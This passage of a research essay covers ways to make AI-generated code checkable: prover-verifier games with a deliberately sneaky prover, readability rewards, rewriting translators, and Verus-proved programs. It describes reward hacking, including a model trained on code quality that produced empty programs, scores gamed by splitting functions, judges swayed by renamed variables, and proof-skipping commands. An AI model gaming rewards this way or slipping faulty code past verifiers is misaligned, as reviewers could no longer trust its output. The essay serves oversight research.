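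Weak tests label wrong programs as correct. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) describes how EvalPlus gave HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, 80 times as many tests, after which models' success rates fell by up to 28.9%. Other tests are faulty and reject correct programs. When OpenAI audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct fixes. Carefully written tests can make labels much more reliable. An independent judge disputed the result in 32.4% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, which inherits existing tests, but in only 1.4% on DeepSWE, which uses its own handwritten checks.

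Faults that the tests miss would do particular damage in a prover-verifier game, because the verifier would learn to accept them. Suppose the helpful role is rewarded for convincing programs that pass the tests, and the sneaky role for convincing programs that fail at least one. If the only tests for `longest_run` are "aaab" and "aabbc", the version that fails on "abbb" counts as correct. The sneaky role earns nothing for writing it, the helpful role earns the full reward, and the verifier is trained to accept it. The verifier would become more robust only to faults that the tests already catch.

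### Questioning a prover about a program

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, applied prover-verifier games to code. Their provers argued about existing programs rather than writing code, and a verifier had to decide whether each program matched a plain-language description of what it should do.

The problems came from APPS, as in the 2024 experiment on reviewers. For each problem, the researchers took two human solutions and had GPT-4o-mini plant a subtle bug in one of them. They kept the altered program only if it was valid Python and failed at least one test. The median edit distance was seven characters. The resulting dataset had 4,877 problems with two programs each, and the researchers held back a tenth of the data for testing.

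GPT-4o played the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the verifier, which could read the program but not run it. Over eight rounds, the researchers trained both models on conversations that had earned them a reward, a method called expert iteration. The verifier earned a reward when its verdict was correct, and a prover earned one when the verifier gave the verdict that prover had argued for. The main protocols differed in who could speak and how often.

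| Protocol | Provers | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| adp | 1 | The prover sends one message and the verifier decides |
| nip | 1 | The verifier asks several questions before deciding |
| mnip | 2 | The verifier questions two provers who can't talk to each other |
| debate | 2 | One prover argues for accepting the program, the other for rejecting it |

Every protocol gave a modest improvement over a verifier that had trained alone. Nip and mnip gave the largest gains, around 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day give the exact accuracies only in charts. Some of the benefit needed no training, since an untrained verifier was more accurate with nip than alone at every difficulty level.

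Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that fewer wrong programs got through. The lone verifier rejected too many programs, and training made this worse. Hammond and Adam-Day report that nip and mnip rejected fewer correct programs than the other protocols did, but they don't give a false positive rate in the text. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the programs are correct, and that the lone verifier accepts 20% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones, which makes it right 59% of the time. If questioning a prover raises these shares to 50% and 10%, accuracy rises by 11 points to 70%, but five times as many wrong programs get through.

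The lone verifier was also a weak baseline. In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true label, in 80% of the conversations at first and in none by the end. The lone verifier then became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the protocols changed little. So part of the original 11% probably came from how the researchers had trained the baseline.

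The evidence on the hardest cases is stronger. The researchers had the verifier judge each test program ten times and counted the programs it got wrong every time. Most protocols had significantly fewer of these than the lone verifier, and mnip had the fewest. A prover could exploit a consistent mistake repeatedly, so this count is more informative about evasion than average accuracy is.

Debate did worse than nip and mnip under the original training, and Hammond and Adam-Day suggest a reason specific to checking things like code. Rejection is easier to argue for than acceptance, even when the program is correct, because the prover arguing for rejection needs to point to only one bug, while the prover arguing for acceptance has to defend every line.

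They also designed zero-knowledge protocols, in which the verifier learns only whether a claim is true. Someone could check such a proof but would learn nothing from it about how the program works. A company that only wants to know whether code works might accept that, but a programmer who has to change the code would still need to read it.

The experiment supports the idea that a weaker model can judge code better with help from a stronger one. It doesn't show that training can make programs themselves more legible, because no prover rewrote anything and no people judged the results. The planted bugs were small mistakes in otherwise sound human solutions, whereas some of the wrong programs from the 2024 experiment took the wrong approach from the start.

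### Rewarding readability directly

A simpler approach is to add a readability score to the training reward. Kadam reviewed 124 studies that trained models to improve a quality of their code, such as readability, speed or security. Of these, 114 measured correctness, but only 15 measured a quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

Kadam also trained two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B-A4B, using GRPO. A program earned the reward if it passed its tests and triggered no warnings from automatic tools that check for poor style and security flaws. Generating several programs and picking the best can produce tidier code even without further training, so Kadam gave the original and trained models four attempts each and used the same tools to choose among the programs that passed the visible tests.

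| Model and method | Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | Cognitive Complexity | Model judge's score (1–5) | HumanEval+ | New contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 31B, one attempt | 26.5 | 9.8 | 3.74 | 96.1% | 27.7% |
| Gemma 31B, best of four | 19.2 | 8.9 | 4.48 | 94.0% | 29.1% |
| Gemma 31B, trained, best of four | 12.9 | 8.4 | 4.51 | 88.3% | 28.1% |
| Gemma 26B, one attempt | 28.9 | 9.7 | 3.96 | 89.2% | 23.0% |
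| Gemma 26B, best of four | 20.7 | 9.9 | 4.27 | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Gemma 26B, trained, best of four | 14.0 | 9.4 | 4.44 | 92.9% | 22.8% |

Training removed about a third of the issues that remained after choosing the best of four. It had much less effect on measures that the reward didn't use. The changes in Cognitive Complexity were within the margin of error, and the model judge, Claude Opus 5.5, clearly preferred the trained model's code only at the 26B size.

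Human ratings showed no reliable difference either. Kadam and a second engineer rated programs for readability and maintainability on a five-point scale, the second engineer without seeing any other scores. Programs from the trained models averaged 0.07 points higher than the best of four, give or take about 0.26. The full sample had 440 programs from four models and up to eleven methods. If Kadam divided it evenly, only about 20 came from the models trained with this reward, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

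The effect on correctness is also unclear. On HumanEval+, which uses the EvalPlus tests, the trained 31B model scored 5.7 points worse than the best of four, and the trained 26B model scored 6.5 points better. Neither model changed measurably on programming contests held after its original training data ended, although the margin of error there was about six points. Kadam suggests that the 31B model's loss may reflect earlier exposure to HumanEval problems, or a starting score so high that it had little room to rise. The experiment therefore neither demonstrates a legibility tax for code nor rules out a moderate one.

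The raters also judged the code's readability, not its correctness, so even a clear improvement in their ratings wouldn't have shown that reviewers catch more faults.

### How a readability score can be gamed

A model rewarded only for code quality can score well by writing almost no code. In work on a training method called REAL, which Kadam reviews, a model trained this way learned to produce empty programs or comments. REAL avoids this by also rewarding correctness. But if developers just add the two rewards, they can recreate the problem on tasks that the model can't solve.

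Suppose a program's reward is $R_i = p_i + \lambda q_i$, where $p_i$ is 1 if it passes the tests and 0 otherwise, $q_i$ is its readability score, and $\lambda$ sets how much readability counts. If every program in a GRPO group fails, only the readability term differs between them, and the advantage becomes

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(q_i - \mu_q)}{\lambda\sigma_q + \varepsilon} \approx \frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

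where $\mu_q$ and $\sigma_q$ are the mean and standard deviation of the readability scores. The weight $\lambda$ cancels out almost completely, so making it smaller barely helps. If four failing programs have readability scores of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the first is an empty program, its advantage is about +1.4. With a reward for tests alone, the model would have learned nothing from this group. Now it learns to write tidier failures.

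Developers can prevent this by rewarding readability only in programs that pass, for example with $R_i = p_i(1 + \lambda q_i)$. Kadam's reward has a similar effect because a program must satisfy both conditions to get any reward. But wrong programs that pass weak tests still get a higher reward for looking tidy, so training makes them tidier too.

A model can easily raise scores based on structure without helping a reader. For example, it could split a tangled function into `part_one`, `part_two` and `part_three`, and a reviewer would have to jump between three places to follow the same logic.

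Model judges don't solve the problem. Kadam cites a study in which every judge tested changed its scores after superficial edits, such as renaming variables or adding comments. On another benchmark, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and only 0.02 for Python. Kadam's own judge agreed with people much better, with a rank correlation of 0.72 against the two raters' average. However, none of the programs behind that figure came from a model trained to score well with the judge, and agreement could fall once training starts to exploit the judge's preferences.

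Even without further training, feedback from a scoring tool can make code follow the tool's rules more closely. Kadam tested a procedure in which a model repeatedly revised its program to remove warnings. Compared with a single attempt, this cut maintainability issues by 61% to 64% on all four models in the main comparison. The revised code also had far fewer issues than the best of four attempts, but the Opus judge rated it lower on every model.

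### Rewriting a correct program

Kim and Lee's split between solving and rewriting suggests another way to use a readability reward. Here is a dense but correct solution to the longest-run problem:

```python
def longest_run(s):
    b = c = 0
    for i in range(len(s)):
        c = c + 1 if i and s[i] == s[i - 1] else 1
        b = b if b > c else c
    return b
```

The variable `c` counts the current run and `b` holds the length of the longest run so far. A translator might split the work into named steps:

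```python
def split_into_runs(text):
    runs = []
    for letter in text:
        if runs and runs[-1][0] == letter:
            runs[-1] = runs[-1] + letter
        else:
            runs.append(letter)
    return runs

def longest_length(runs):
    return max(len(run) for run in runs)

def longest_run(text):
    return longest_length(split_into_runs(text))
```

For "aabbbc", the first helper function returns "aa", "bbb" and "c", and the second returns 3. A reviewer can check each function separately.

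A researcher can check whether the rewrite changed the code's behavior by running both versions on the same inputs. The original supplies the expected outputs, so a computer can try millions of strings without anyone working out the answers by hand. The two versions agree on every string with at least one letter, including "aabbbc", "aaab" and "abbb". But on an empty string, the dense version returns 0 while the rewrite crashes, because Python's `max` has nothing to compare. A test that used only random ten-letter strings would never find this difference.

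Random tests can also miss differences within the kinds of inputs they cover. If two programs disagree on a share $p$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all agree is $(1-p)^n$. After 1,000 agreements, a researcher can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below about 0.3%. The programs could still disagree on about 420 billion of the 141 trillion ten-letter strings.

In this example, the versions agree on every string that isn't empty, because after each letter `c` equals the length of the last item in `runs` and `b` equals the length of the longest item. Both statements are true after the first letter. If the next letter is the same, `c` and the last item both grow by one. If it is different, `c` returns to 1 and the list gains a new item of length 1. Making `longest_length` return 0 for an empty list makes the versions agree on the empty string too.

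Real programs are rarely this easy to reason about, and models often fail at such rewrites. Kadam cites the SWE-NFI benchmark, on which at most 70% of agents' valid outputs improved a non-functional quality, such as speed or readability, without changing what the program did. On another benchmark, SWE-Refactor, a Codex agent succeeded at only 39.4% of the harder restructuring tasks in Java.

A faithful translator would also have to preserve faults. If it were allowed to change a program's behaviour, it could introduce faults as well as fix them, and tests might not reveal which it had done. Given the version of `longest_run` that fails on "abbb", developers would do better to have the translator keep the behaviour and report the fault separately, even though a silent repair would help the user. They would also have to compare running times, since the rewrite above copies each run as it grows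 and would be slower on very long ones.

### Code that comes with a proof

A proof can show that a program behaves as required on every input, not just on a tested sample, and a computer can check the proof. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such proofs together with its programs. One model proposes specifications, which state precisely what a program must do, and another writes programs and proofs in the programming language Rust to meet them. A tool called Verus checks each attempt, and the researchers train the second model only on the attempts that pass.

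The reviewer can then read the specification instead of the code. For the longest-run problem, two conditions on the result $n$ are enough:

- The text contains a stretch of $n$ neighbouring letters that are all the same.
- It contains no longer stretch of this kind.

The faulty version of `longest_run` could never pass, because it returns 1 for "abbb", which contains a run of three b's. It would fail no matter how tangled the code was or which inputs a reviewer would have tried.

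The specification can still be wrong. If its author forgets the second condition, a program that always returns 0 will pass, since a stretch of no letters is trivially uniform. Wilf and colleagues illustrate their method with a sorting function that must return a sorted list. If that were the only condition, a program that discards the list and returns an empty one would also pass. If a model writes the specification too, a loose specification could mislead reviewers just as weak tests do now.

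The reviewer also has to read the conditions on the input. A proof that a function finds the largest item in any non-empty list guarantees nothing about an empty one. Verus has commands that make it accept code without checking it. Wilf and colleagues use one to test whether a specification is well formed before the program is written. A reviewer, or preferably an automatic search, has to make sure that the finished program contains no such command. The guarantee also depends on Verus and the software it relies on having no relevant faults. It covers only what the specification mentions, so a proved program may still be slow or hard to modify.

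Verus rejects some correct programs because it can't prove them correct without extra hints from their author. Wilf and colleagues therefore trained only on accepted programs instead of a method like GRPO, which would have penalised correct programs that Verus couldn't verify.

Their model had only 3 billion parameters, and success was limited. On 78 short problems it hadn't trained on, it produced an accepted program on the first attempt 25.3% of the time. A model trained without newly proposed specifications did so 11.0% of the time. When the researchers trained on every attempt, whether or not Verus had accepted it, the rate fell from 25.3% to 11.3%. Reliable labels therefore helped a great deal compared with no labels, but the experiment didn't compare them with labels from ordinary tests.

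The proposed specifications were also only practice material, so they didn't have to match what anyone wanted. For real software, somebody has to turn a request into precise conditions. In their work on code, Hammond and Adam-Day assume that this is impractical or impossible for the tasks they have in mind, so their verifier works from descriptions in ordinary language.

### Which mathematical results extend to programs

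The code experiments test only parts of what researchers found in school mathematics.

| Finding in mathematics | Evidence for programs |
|---|---|
| Training for correctness alone made solutions harder for people to judge | When Wen and colleagues rewarded passing the full tests, any rise in mistaken approvals was much smaller than with two simple tests |
| Verifiers became harder to fool over several rounds | Hammond and Adam-Day found fewer consistent mistakes than with a lone verifier, but report no attacks by newly trained provers |
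| People judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately in later rounds | Neither Hammond and Adam-Day nor Kadam had people judge whether programs were correct |
| Legibility training reduced correctness | Kadam's reward for fewer warnings had opposite effects on two models, and it wasn't legibility training |
| A separate translator kept almost all the solver's answers | Kim and Lee tested this only on mathematics, and rewriting benchmarks suggest that code will be harder |

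The largest gap in the evidence on human review is how legibility training affects people's accuracy. Kim and Lee list a study with human readers as future work even for mathematics. A study on code could compare reviewers' verdicts on original programs and on a translator's rewrites, but the researchers would need to confirm that each rewrite kept the original's faults. Otherwise, a lower false positive rate might only mean that the translator had removed the faults that reviewers usually miss.
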